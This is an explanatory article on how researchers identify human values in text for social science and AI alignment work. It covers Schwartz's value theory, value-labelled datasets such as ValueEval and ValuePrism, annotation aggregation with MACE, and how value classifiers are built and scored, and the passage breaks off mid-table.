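# Automatic Identification of Human Values in Text and Its Use in Aligning AI Systems

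## What does it mean to identify a value in a text?

Value identification is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A person or a program reads a passage, perhaps an argument, a social media post or a chatbot's reply, and assigns it value labels, which name the human values it draws on, such as security, equality or respect for tradition. Social scientists use these labels to study public debate. Engineers use them to rank posts in a feed, train language models and check how those models behave, since an AI system that ought to respect people's values needs a way to identify which values are at stake.

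Writers seldom name the values they rely on. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), the first attempt to find such values by computer, begins with the argument that social media is good for us because it makes our lives much easier, though it may make people less polite. The argument doesn't state that an easy life is worth having, but it will persuade only people who think so and who value a comfortable life more than politeness. Another example in the paper, the claim that "anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted", mentions no value at all, but relies on its audience caring about proper behaviour or a safe country.

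To identify these unstated values, Kiesel and colleagues asked their annotators (the people who label the texts) the same yes-or-no question about each of 54 values. If someone made this argument and a listener asked, "Why is that good?", might the answer be, for example, "Because it is good to have a comfortable life"?

### Schwartz's definition and his circle of values

Most of this work takes its idea of a value from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) lists five features on which researchers broadly agreed: a value is a belief, it concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, it holds across situations, it guides how people choose and judge, and it ranks above or below a person's other values in a system of priorities. By these criteria, security and independence are values, while thirst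 and a preference for blue ties are not.

The social media argument involves all five features. A reader has to recognise the belief that a comfortable life, which is an end state, is desirable in general and not just in this case. For that belief to guide a judgement of social media, the reader must also rank comfort above politeness. The ranking matters most, because nearly everyone would call both good.

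The definition does not specify which values there are. Schwartz derived ten types from three requirements of every person and society: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, answers the need for people to restrain impulses that would hurt others. He arranged the ten types in a circle according to how compatible they are to pursue together. Seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence are on opposing sides. Tradition and stimulation are also opposed, because accepting inherited customs inhibits the search for novelty. Benevolence and conformity are neighbours because both involve behaving in ways one's close group approves of. Two broad oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence, which means concern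 for others beyond one's own interests.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 narrower values because they had found that some of the ten hid important differences. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, but how much people valued their personal security did not predict their view.

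| Value in the 10-value version | Its goal, in brief | Values in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction: thought; self-direction: action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Power: dominance; power: resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
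| Security | Safety and stability | Security: personal; security: societal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conformity: rules; conformity: interpersonal |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence: caring; benevolence: dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism: concern; universalism: nature; universalism: tolerance |

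The rows run roughly in the order of the circle, on which universalism, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row. Schwartz and colleagues compare the arrangement to the colour wheel because the motivations shade into one another and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience. This makes it harder to label texts. A sentence about protecting women from violence could go under security: societal if its motive is to avert a danger, or under universalism: concern if its motive is empathy or justice, and often the motive can't be inferred from the sentence.

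The theory has wide support, but the evidence comes from people rating themselves on questionnaires. The 1994 article drew on 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers or university students. The 2012 study tested the finer version on 6,059 people in 10 countries. It supported the distinction between the 19 values and largely supported their order, though the position of universalism: nature was in some doubt. The same structure need not hold in texts, because an argument can easily appeal to two opposed values that a person may have trouble pursuing together. Kiesel and colleagues found that most of the arguments they studied drew on values from both halves of the circle at once, whether it was divided into personal and social values or into self-protecting and growth-seeking ones.

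The other common scheme is moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham. It traces moral judgment to a small set of intuitive concerns, usually five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each has a good and a bad pole, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, note that much early work on moral language used this theory, helped by word lists that assign each word to a foundation and to its good or bad pole, so a program can detect a foundation by looking words up. Each foundation is broader than Schwartz's values, but together they cover less ground, since they leave out pleasure, success and wealth, which his circle includes. The foundations are also vague, and Kiesel and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to sort arguments by foundation in which the human labellers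 agreed poorly.

### Four readings of one label

People who use a value label on a sentence may take it in at least four ways. A sentence from the data for ValueEval'24, a competition in which programs labelled sentences from news articles and political manifestos with Schwartz's 19 values, shows how much these can differ. *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024* (Yunis, 2024) reproduces the sentence. Its speakers had hoped for "recourse to justice for our dead family members", and it had not come. The label in the data is universalism: concern, the commitment to equality, justice and protection for all people.

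On one reading, labeling a text with a value means that the text invokes that value. A complaint that invokes justice, for example, has force only if justice matters, whoever wrote it. Kiesel and colleagues' question "Why is that good?" tests only whether a text invokes a value. In the American part of their dataset, which is nearly all of it, paid crowdworkers wrote one argument for and one against an assigned topic, so the texts are weak evidence of what their writers believed.

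A stronger reading is that the writer holds the value. The relatives surely do care about justice, but the sentence sounds like a quotation in a news story, and we can't learn the journalist's convictions from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, built a dataset of news reports that links every label to a named actor as well as to a stretch of text. None of the seven earlier value datasets in their comparison did this. The introduction to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) suggests that finding the values behind our arguments "can reveal our deepest motivations", and sometimes it can. But people who want to persuade choose reasons that will appeal to their audience, and a politician who invokes tradition before a conservative crowd may not care much about it.

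A label can also record what a reader perceives. Someone else might see devotion to family in the relatives' sentence and choose benevolence: caring. The competition's own guidance, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), offers some support for this choice, because it applies benevolence: caring to family and friends and universalism: concern to people in general. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, base their whole method on treating labels as records of what readers perceive. Their annotators all thought that a post reminding people that not every disability is visible strongly expressed universalism: concern, and all agreed that it did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging strangers and others saw little humility in it. Epstein and colleagues regard both answers as valid.

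The same reader can identify values from two standpoints. Participants in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) recorded the values relevant to a judgment twice, once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects, with instructions not to blend the two.

Finally, the label may mean that the action or event described serves the value. In the earlier example, the event did not serve justice, because the relatives did not get it. Annotators for *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) made this kind of judgment when they marked whether a value supports or opposes an action. An artificial agent choosing between options needs this reading most. It is also the reading on which a text can be wrong, since a speaker may invoke safety to defend a measure that makes nobody safer.

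### Presence and polarity

Presence is whether a text refers to a value, and polarity is whether the text supports or opposes it. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier (a program that assigns labels) for presence and another for polarity, and ran both on more than six million Reddit posts. They found a very negative stance towards conformity in Reddit's vegan community. With presence labels alone, an analyst would have seen only that conformity comes up there, and might well have concluded that vegans value it.

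Of the seven earlier datasets that Wang and colleagues compare, five record a direction and two record only whether the value is present. Some researchers discard the direction even when the data includes it. The ValueEval'24 data has two columns for each value, "attained" and "constrained", with 0.5 in both where the direction is unclear. Yeste and Rosso, following earlier practice, merged the two columns into a single label that shows only whether the value is present.

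Direction may not mean the same thing in every dataset that keeps it. In the ValueEval'24 scheme, "attained" means that whatever the sentence describes helps to fulfil the value, so the relatives' sentence counts as constraining universalism: concern, even though the speakers plainly support justice. In *Touché 2024*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024) give the similar case of a defence budget that went "out of control", which constrains power: resources although nobody in the sentence opposes resources.

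*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a different scale, scoring a comment 0 if it opposes or undermines a value, 1 if it endorses the value weakly and 2 if it does so strongly. The relatives' sentence would presumably score a 1 or a 2. Two datasets can therefore give opposite signs to the same words without either being wrong, so anyone who pools them has to check whether the sign describes the speaker's attitude or the events described.

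Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh add a fourth mark, X, for a value that the comment does not express. They distinguish X from 0 because not expressing a value isn't evidence that the writer cares little about it. Many topics give the writer no reason to mention it.

### From labels to people's priorities

An AI system usually uses labelled texts to learn what the people it affects care about, and in what order. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) call this task value inference and divide it into three steps. Identification finds which values are relevant to a context, such as freedom and safety in a debate over pandemic rules. Estimation works out how each person ranks those values. Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group, which requires an ethical choice. A utilitarian rule keeps the group ranking close to the majority's,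 while an egalitarian rule keeps it as close as possible to that of the person whose ranking is furthest from it.

Kiesel and colleagues use "identification" to mean finding the values behind a given text, while Liscio and colleagues use it to mean listing the values that matter in a given decision. The two are connected because one way to make such a list is to read what people have written about the decision. In *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio (2024) later revised the scheme to include both. Identification still produces the list, a new classification step labels people's written reasons with values from it, and estimation uses those labels together with people's choices. Aggregation is no longer part of value inference itself.

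The steps depend on one another, so an error in one affects the others. Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. Her software agent detects that it may have her priorities wrong. The list of values may lack one she cares about, in which case interpreting her comments more accurately won't help. The agent may also have misread her behaviour, or the error may be in the aggregation, and she disputes that she differs from the group as much as the system calculated. The designers would have to correct a different step in each case.

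*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) treats a value on a list as just a name, which acquires meaning only within a particular domain. So even when the list and the rankings are right, an agent that plans train journeys may lack the information to tell which of two routes better serves the value its user puts first. Supplying this information is called grounding, and deriving it automatically from people's behaviour or stated comparisons is called value learning.

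Labels taken from text can be used at three points in this process. They can help build the list of values, when researchers read people's opinions and collect the values that recur. They can tag items, such as the posts that a feed has to rank. They can also serve as evidence of someone's priorities. This last use is the most demanding, because the label has to mean that the writer holds the value. There is still a reason to attempt it. According to Liscio's thesis, choices alone often leave a person's values unclear, and people reveal more when they explain their choices. When choices and explanations pointed to different values, his method prioritized the explanations, and its estimates were closer to those of human judges than estimates from choices alone or explanations alone.

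Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh are more guarded. They had a language model rate comments from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and they compared two people only on values that both had addressed. Persuasion was more likely when those values aligned. They present this as a finding about the values people express and do not claim to have measured the values people have. Neither use of the labels gives an agent a way to merge conflicting rankings or choose which train to recommend.

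### How researchers score a value classifier

A sentence may express no value, one value or several, and teams that entered ValueEval'24 had to allow for this. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) therefore treats the task as multi-label classification, in which a program makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every value on every sentence. Researchers compare these decisions with the annotators' labels, which they take as correct. Precision is the share of the program's yes answers that match the labels, and recall is the share of the annotators' yes labels that the program found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are reasonably high.

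In an invented test, a program looks for two values in 100 sentences. Security: societal occurs in 20 of the sentences, and the program flags 25, 15 of them correctly. Humility occurs in 2, and the program flags one sentence, incorrectly.

| Value | True cases | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: societal | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
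| Humility | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, here about 0.33. Humility lowers the average as much as "security: societal" raises it, although humility occurs a tenth as often. Pooling all the decisions before computing F1 would give 0.63, because the more common value would dominate. Researchers who want a program to notice rare values therefore prefer the macro average, though it makes their scores look poor.

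Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would be badly misleading. The program in the example is right about humility in 97 sentences out of 100 but never found it. The same problem occurs with real data. The best classifier in Kiesel and colleagues' 2022 experiments had an accuracy of 0.92 but a macro F1 of 0.25 over the 53 values that occurred in the test arguments. A trivial program that answered yes to every value for every argument had perfect recall, a precision of 0.08 and a macro F1 of 0.16, so the baseline for judging a classifier's macro F1 is 0.16 rather than zero.

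## How are value lists and labelled texts made?

To train or test a value classifier, people must first settle on a value list and label many texts with it. Kiesel and colleagues did both for arguments in 2022, and later researchers have either extended their procedure or deliberately departed from it.

### A list of 54 values

They started from the questionnaire items under Schwartz's 19 values, such as being humble or having a stable society. They then used a sample of their arguments to compare these items with three other well-known lists: a 36-value survey that Milton Rokeach published in 1973, an inventory for counselling and therapy, and the World Values Survey, which has polled people in dozens of countries since 1981. The comparison led them to add nine values, including privacy, courage and a comfortable life, to 45 from Schwartz.

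Seven of the nine fitted easily into Schwartz's categories. "Be logical" and "have an objective view" did not, because neither relates directly to the universal needs Schwartz derived his values from, so the researchers made a twentieth category for them, universalism: objectivity. This category is needed for labelling arguments, though perhaps not for a questionnaire about what people want from life. Annotators later found the wish for an objective view behind 13% of the American arguments, slightly more than the wish for good health.

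The annotators could also report values they thought the list lacked. They sent in 48 suggestions, such as "be fair" and "be modern". The researchers found that existing values, alone or in combination, already covered most of these, and concluded that the list needed fuller descriptions more than new entries.

The 54 values form the bottom level of a hierarchy, with the 20 categories above them and the broad oppositions of Schwartz's circle above those. Annotators assign only the values, and the categories are added automatically. For example, an argument labelled "have a safe country" also receives the category "security: societal".

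### Three crowdworkers and a yes-or-no question

Every argument in the dataset has a conclusion, a premise, and a mark that shows whether the premise supports or attacks the conclusion. In one argument, the conclusion is "we should adopt an austerity regime" and the premise is that austerity will help reduce the country's deficit. The argument's final labels are "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible".

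Of the 5,270 arguments, 5,020 came from one American collection covering 71 controversial topics. The other 250 came from a Chinese question-and-answer site (100), an Indian website that collects points for debates (100) and the editorials of a pan-African news platform (50). Students from those regions recommended the sources as authentic. Most conclusions in the African editorials were implicit, so the researchers had to piece them together from several sentences.

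Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, labelled the arguments. They had to imagine someone making the argument and then answer the question "Why is that good?" for one value at a time. According to the instructions, one to five values are typical for an argument, and more than ten should be rare.

Three people answered all 54 questions for each argument, which came to about 850,000 judgements. They took an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per question, including the time spent reading the argument. Kiesel and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between annotators to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, which is plausible given this pace.

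After a trial round, Kiesel and colleagues chose 27 annotators to label most of the data. They required all annotators to be in the United States, with the aim of ensuring good English, and collected no other personal details. A small group in one country therefore decided which values were expressed in African editorials and Chinese forum posts, sometimes with the help of a note explaining a local term such as the "996" overtime system. The researchers acknowledge that such annotators may misread values in texts from other cultures. They use the non-American arguments to test whether classifiers work on unfamiliar sources, and do not claim that these arguments represent the cultures they come from.

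### How MACE merges the answers

Three annotators often give different answers, but a classifier usually trains on only one. The simplest way to choose that answer is by majority vote, but this gives careless annotators as much weight as careful ones. Kiesel and colleagues instead used MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a program that Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) presented in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. MACE addresses a circular problem. We could work out the correct labels if we knew which annotators to trust, but we would need those labels to judge the annotators.

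Hovy and colleagues solve for both together. They suppose that each item *i* has one true label, T<sub>i</sub>, and that each annotator *j* has a fixed probability θ<sub>j</sub> of paying attention. An attentive annotator gives the true label. An inattentive one, whom they call a spammer, picks an answer from a personal habit ξ<sub>j</sub>, such as nearly always clicking "no", that has nothing to do with the item. The probability that annotator *j* gives answer *a* when the truth is *t* is therefore

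P(a | t) = θ<sub>j</sub> · [a = t] + (1 − θ<sub>j</sub>) · ξ<sub>j</sub>(a),

where the square bracket equals 1 if the answer matches the truth and 0 otherwise. The program begins with random guesses for every θ and ξ. It uses them to calculate how probable each label is for each item, re-estimates θ and ξ from those probabilities, and repeats the cycle 50 times. It does all this from 100 different starting points and keeps the solution that best fits the answers people actually gave.

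In an invented example of this weighting, Ann says that an argument draws on humility, while Bob and Carl say it doesn't. The program has estimated that Ann pays attention 90% of the time and otherwise guesses yes or no with equal probability. It has estimated that Bob and Carl pay attention only 20% of the time and otherwise click "no" in nine cases out of ten. The probability of Ann's "yes" is 0.95 if humility is present and 0.05 if it is absent, so her answer favours "present" by 19 to 1. The probability of each "no" from Bob or Carl is 0.72 if humility is present and 0.92 if it is absent, so each is only weak evidence of absence. Together, the three answers make it about 92% probable that humility is present, although the majority said it wasn't.

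Hovy and colleagues tested the method on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the right answers. It recovered 93% of the correct labels when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90% for majority voting. It beat majority voting by one point on one of the other tasks and matched it on the other. Its estimates of annotators' reliability tracked their actual accuracy more closely than any measure based on agreement between annotators. In simulations with many spammers, it needed fewer good annotators than majority voting.

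Those tasks have right answers in a way that value labelling may not. Hovy and colleagues assume that an annotator who tries always gets the label right, though they concede that this is unrealistic. Under this assumption, a careful reader who sees humility where others don't may get the same low score as someone who clicks at random. Kiesel and colleagues ran MACE separately for each value, so a low score on humility did not reduce an annotator's weight on other values. They also did not use the scores to exclude annotators, as some researchers do according to *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which compares ways of filtering spammers. MACE assigned more than ten values to each of 48 arguments, and Kiesel and colleagues cut these by hand to the five to seven most prevalent.

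### The ValueEval corpora

The 2022 dataset was small for training a classifier, and 95% of its arguments were American. To address both problems, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, expanded it to 9,324 arguments for ValueEval'23, a competition in which 39 teams submitted classifiers. Three crowdworkers again judged each argument for all 54 values, but the classifiers had to predict only the 20 categories.

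| Source | Arguments | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | 7,368 | Crowdworkers' arguments on 71 topics common in the US |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | 1,098 | Comments on proposals, from an EU consultation platform |
| Group Discussion Ideas | 399 | Pros and cons on topics in Indian news |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 279 | Islamic sermons, letters and sayings |
| Zhihu | 100 | Answers from a Chinese question-and-answer site |
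| *The New York Times* | 80 | Articles on epidemics and vaccination |

The American collection in the first row still supplies 79% of the arguments, and none of the African editorials remain. The texts are also less varied than the list of sources suggests, because the researchers reworked many of them to fit the premise-and-conclusion format. For the Nahj al-Balagha, they deduced the conclusions themselves and reversed a few premises to create more opposing arguments.

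The last three sources differ from the rest and form a separate set for testing classifiers on unfamiliar material. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) reports that about nine in ten of the main arguments fall under at least two value categories, compared with 41% of the *New York Times* arguments and 33% of those from the Nahj al-Balagha. About 15% of the newspaper arguments received no value. A program trained on texts by people who were paid to argue a case will have learned to assign more values per text than it will find in journalism.

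Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) make the broader objection in *ValuesML* that explicit arguments are only a small part of political communication, so a dataset of arguments is a poor guide to news and speeches. Their own corpus, which supplied the data for ValueEval'24, has 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and excerpts from party manifestos in nine languages. Instead of crowdworkers, they used 66 annotators who had done research on values. They admit that experts agree with one another only modestly more than lay people do, but justify the expense by saying that experts apply Schwartz's theory more consistently.

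These annotators read whole texts and marked the passages that referred to a value, rather than answering 54 questions per text. For each passage, they chose from Schwartz's 19 values, a list that no longer includes "universalism: objectivity", and recorded whether the value was attained or constrained. This was unclear in only 0.2% of cases.

The guidelines made finer distinctions than a question to a crowdworker could. Under Touché's guidelines, for instance, a text counts as power: resources only if money matters to the decision under discussion, as when a writer complains of "huge" costs. Mentioning budgets or growth is not enough. When annotators disagreed, more experienced experts called curators settled the label, so the final labels come from discussion and judgement, whereas those in the earlier corpora relied on MACE. Software then split the texts into sentences, so a program that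 reads one sentence at a time lacks the context that the annotators had.

In *Overview of Touché 2024*, Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) report large differences between languages in how often values occur. Annotators found a value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the French ones. Each language had its own texts and its own team of annotators, so Israeli news and politics may be that much more concerned with values, or the Hebrew team may have labelled more generously. The figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Across all languages, the most common value is "security: societal", at 8.6% of sentences, while humility appears in 0.2%, or roughly 150 of the 74,231 sentences.

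### Everyday scenarios, tweets and labels from GPT-4

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built *ValueNet* to help chatbots respond to what their users care about. It has 21,374 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations, each paired with one of Schwartz's ten original values. The researchers found the descriptions by searching an existing collection for words connected with each value. This is quick, but it favours descriptions that contain the name of the value or a closely related word, whereas the arguments in Kiesel and colleagues' data often draw on unstated values.

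For ValueNet, Qiu and colleagues had four crowdworkers judge whether a situation was positive for a value, negative for it or unrelated to it, and converted the answers to +1, −1 and 0. They describe this number as a utility, meaning that an action with a higher score should be more desirable to someone who holds the value. The annotators judge the action itself and don't have to reconstruct an arguer's reasons. The researchers kept only the items on which at least three of the four workers agreed, so a classifier that does well on ValueNet has succeeded on the easier cases. In a second version, they restored the contested items and labelled them "unrelated", which treats situations people disagree about as ones where the value plays no part.

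The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Hoover and colleagues published in 2020, uses the other common scheme, moral foundations theory. It contains about 35,000 tweets from seven areas of public discussion, including the Black Lives Matter and MeToo movements, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 American election. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet. Ten labels cover the good and bad poles of the theory's five foundations, and another marks tweets with no moral content.

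A tweet that condemns cruelty is labelled as harm even though its writer favours care, so the poles do not mark support and opposition. Scharfbillig and colleagues think that the foundations suit research on moralised language. They preferred Schwartz's values for their own corpus because these include goals that are not specifically moral, such as power, and because the circle can be used to predict which values should go together. They add that the evidence that the foundations apply across cultures is more mixed.

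The labels in ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*, came from the language model GPT-4 rather than from people. The researchers took 31,000 situations that users had typed into Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts, and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each one. GPT-4 also had to explain each item and mark whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The dataset has 218,000 entries, about 98,000 of them values. GPT-4 had no fixed list to choose from and used some 4,200 different names for the values.

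Three crowdworkers then checked each of GPT-4's entries. All three approved the entry in 91% of cases, and they suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35% of the time. These figures are good evidence that GPT-4's suggestions are sensible, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because it is much easier to accept a plausible answer than to think of a missing one. The researchers also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with the entries for 100 situations. They found no statistically significant differences between groups, though this doesn't show that the entries represent every group equally well.

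### Axies: finding the values in one debate

ValuePrism already departs from the practice of choosing a list of values first and then applying it to texts. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues argue against that practice in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*. Someone planning a region's switch to green energy, for example, learns little from hearing that residents prefer security to self-direction, and more from knowing how they weigh an unspoilt landscape against energy independence. Their procedure, Axies (from the Greek word for values), produces a list of values for a single debate from what people have written about it.

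They tried it on two sets of comments from Dutch public consultations: 59,461 on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 on the energy policy of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In the first phase, exploration, each annotator reads comments one at a time and writes down any value that seems to lie behind them, with a name and some keywords. Nobody can read 59,000 comments, so software chooses the order. It converts every comment and every recorded value into a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then looks for the comment that is least like anything the group has already seen and least like any value this annotator has already recorded:

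next comment = the *o* with the largest d(o), where d(o) is the distance from *o* to the nearest of those comments and values.

This keeps directing annotators towards opinions that the list may not cover. They stop after a long run of comments in which they find nothing to add. On average, they reached that point in a little over an hour.

In the second phase, consolidation, three annotators merge their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they decide whether to combine the two, reword them or leave them alone. Finally, they write a goal for each value, to say what holding it means in this debate, and check the list against Schwartz's definition. They leave out the requirement that values hold across situations, because Axies is meant to find values for one situation. Some of what it finds therefore doesn't count as values in Schwartz's sense, and may be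 better described as the forms that broader values take in a particular place.

Two groups of three produced a list for each debate. On energy, one group's 14 values included landscape preservation, energy independence, regional benefits and distrust. The group defined distrust as the view that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems for them, which sounds more like a political position than a value. Distrust was also the only entry that crowdworkers, on average, rated as unclear.

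Liscio and colleagues then compared these lists with Schwartz's original ten values. Two graduate students with a background in policy rated how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They rated the list made for each debate higher than Schwartz's, and the gap was wider for energy, the narrower subject. Crowdworkers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the COVID-19 ones. But when labelling 100 comments from each debate, the crowdworkers used the Axies values more often and agreed more about where they applied.

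The test is limited because the annotators who made the lists were all values researchers in the Netherlands. Liscio and colleagues also did not compare Axies with the same procedure without the software, so it is unknown how much the language processing contributed. It is also unclear how much the result depends on who carries out the procedure. The two groups' lists for the same debate were not identical. The researchers call them consistent because crowdworkers had applied every value in one list to at least one comment that also received some value from the other, which is a weak standard. Some matches are convincing, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security", but others are less so, such as "planning for rainy days" and "technical reliability".

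### Free-form values from language models

More recent work uses language models to read the texts. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, point out that no survey can keep up with events. The World Values Survey, for example, includes a question about trust in the World Health Organization but could never cover every institution. They trained two small language models on paragraphs from which people had extracted observations, evaluations and calls to action. In a blind test on 32 further paragraphs, judges could not tell the models' extractions from those of two human annotators and generally rated them about as highly, although one of the annotators was rated higher.

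The system extracts whole statements. From interviews with mothers in India about colostrum, the first milk after a birth, it extracted the view that colostrum is "dirty". This is more informative than the label "security: personal", but it is a belief about milk, and a reader still has to infer that the underlying value is health or purity. Friedman and colleagues call the extracted values plausible implications of the text and warn against attributing them to the writers.

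Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, kept to short names. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options, and asked the language model GPT-4o for the core value behind each option in one to four words. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in her small town, it answered "fulfillment" and "stability". The full set came to 2,288 different values, too many for anyone to compare, so the researchers grouped them in three rounds with a method that other researchers had developed for conversations with AI systems. In each round, software clustered values with similar meanings and GPT-4o named the clusters. The method shrinks the list by the same proportion every time:

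n<sub>l</sub> / n<sub>l−1</sub> = (n<sub>top</sub> / n<sub>base</sub>)<sup>1/(L−1)</sup>

Here n<sub>l</sub> is the number of groups at level *l*, n<sub>base</sub> is 2,288, n<sub>top</sub> is the number wanted at the top, and *L* is the number of levels. Chen and colleagues set both n<sub>top</sub> and *L* to 4, so each level should have about 12% as many entries as the one below. After they merged near-duplicates, the levels had 2,288, 175, 33 and 4 entries.

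Two authors checked 800 of GPT-4o's answers, and both accepted 92% of them. As with ValuePrism, the checkers judged answers they were shown, but this time they also saw GPT-4o's reasons for each answer.

The four groups at the top are exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They closely resemble the four ends of Schwartz's two oppositions: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The resemblance at most suggests that Schwartz's structure is present in what people write, because the researchers chose the number four, and GPT-4o, which named both the values and the groups, was surely trained on a good deal of text about Schwartz.

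### Fixed or discovered?

A fixed list lets researchers compare results across studies. Of Kiesel and colleagues' 54 values, 41 have a counterpart in the World Values Survey, so a researcher could check whether the values in a region's arguments match what people there say in surveys. No such check is possible for "landscape preservation". Even if two groups drew up their lists from the same comments, someone would have to decide which of their values correspond.

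Datasets that use the same value names aren't always fairly comparable, though. ValueNet and ValueEval'24 both use Schwartz's values, but a −1 in ValueNet records how people asked about one value judged an action, while "constrained" in ValueEval'24 records how an expert interpreted a passage in a news story or manifesto. The Hebrew and French figures also suggest that two teams with the same list and training may differ in how readily they apply the list.

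Using a fixed list also means spending effort on values that hardly come up, and it can miss distinctions that matter locally. Humility is so rare in the ValueEval'24 corpus that a program has almost no examples to learn from. In the energy consultation, Schwartz's universalism and self-direction each covered several of the values residents' comments suggested, while stimulation and tradition matched almost none. A planner using only Schwartz's list would not have seen the choices residents were arguing about.

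A fixed list is therefore easiest to justify for comparing countries, periods or language models, and a discovered list for informing a particular decision. Researchers who choose a discovered list can still make some of these comparisons with little extra work if they also have a small sample of texts labelled with a fixed list. Liscio and colleagues knew how the energy values related to Schwartz's only because crowdworkers had labelled the same 100 comments with both lists.

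## How do classifiers assign value labels, and how accurate are they?

The simplest value classifiers count how many words in a text appear on a list for each value, such as the lists made for moral foundations. This takes little compute, and anyone can check why a text received its label. But the method misses the appeal to safety in "anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted", which contains no word for safety, and it may wrongly assign the value of security to a sentence about a security deposit.

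Researchers now often give the word counts to a larger model as extra input. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* tests this with psychological dictionaries, lists of emotional and moral words, and a list made for Schwartz's values. Models with these additions rarely beat a well-tuned model without them, and some additions made the results much worse.

### From a text to a set of labels

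Most classifiers in the ValueEval competitions have been fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a neural network, such as BERT or its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It has learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text. To fine-tune it, researchers add one output for each value and train the network further on labelled examples.

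If *h* is the list of numbers for a text, the output for value *k* multiplies *h* by a set of weights w<sub>k</sub>, adds a constant b<sub>k</sub>, and converts the resulting score z<sub>k</sub> into a probability:

z<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> · h + b<sub>k</sub>,  p<sub>k</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z<sub>k</sub></sup>)

The classifier assigns value k if its probability p<sub>k</sub> reaches a threshold τ<sub>k</sub>. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is −log p<sub>k</sub> if the annotators assigned the value and −log(1 − p<sub>k</sub>) if they didn't. A confident mistake therefore adds a much larger penalty than an uncertain one. Because each value has its own output, the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and a text can receive several labels or none.

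One example is the earlier argument for austerity, that it will reduce the country's deficit. According to Kiesel and colleagues, the runner-up in ValueEval'23 joined each argument's stance, premise and conclusion into one text, with markers between them. The scores below are invented, but the labels are the annotators' own, converted from values to categories.

| Category | Score z | Probability p | Annotators | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
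|---|---|---|---|---|---|
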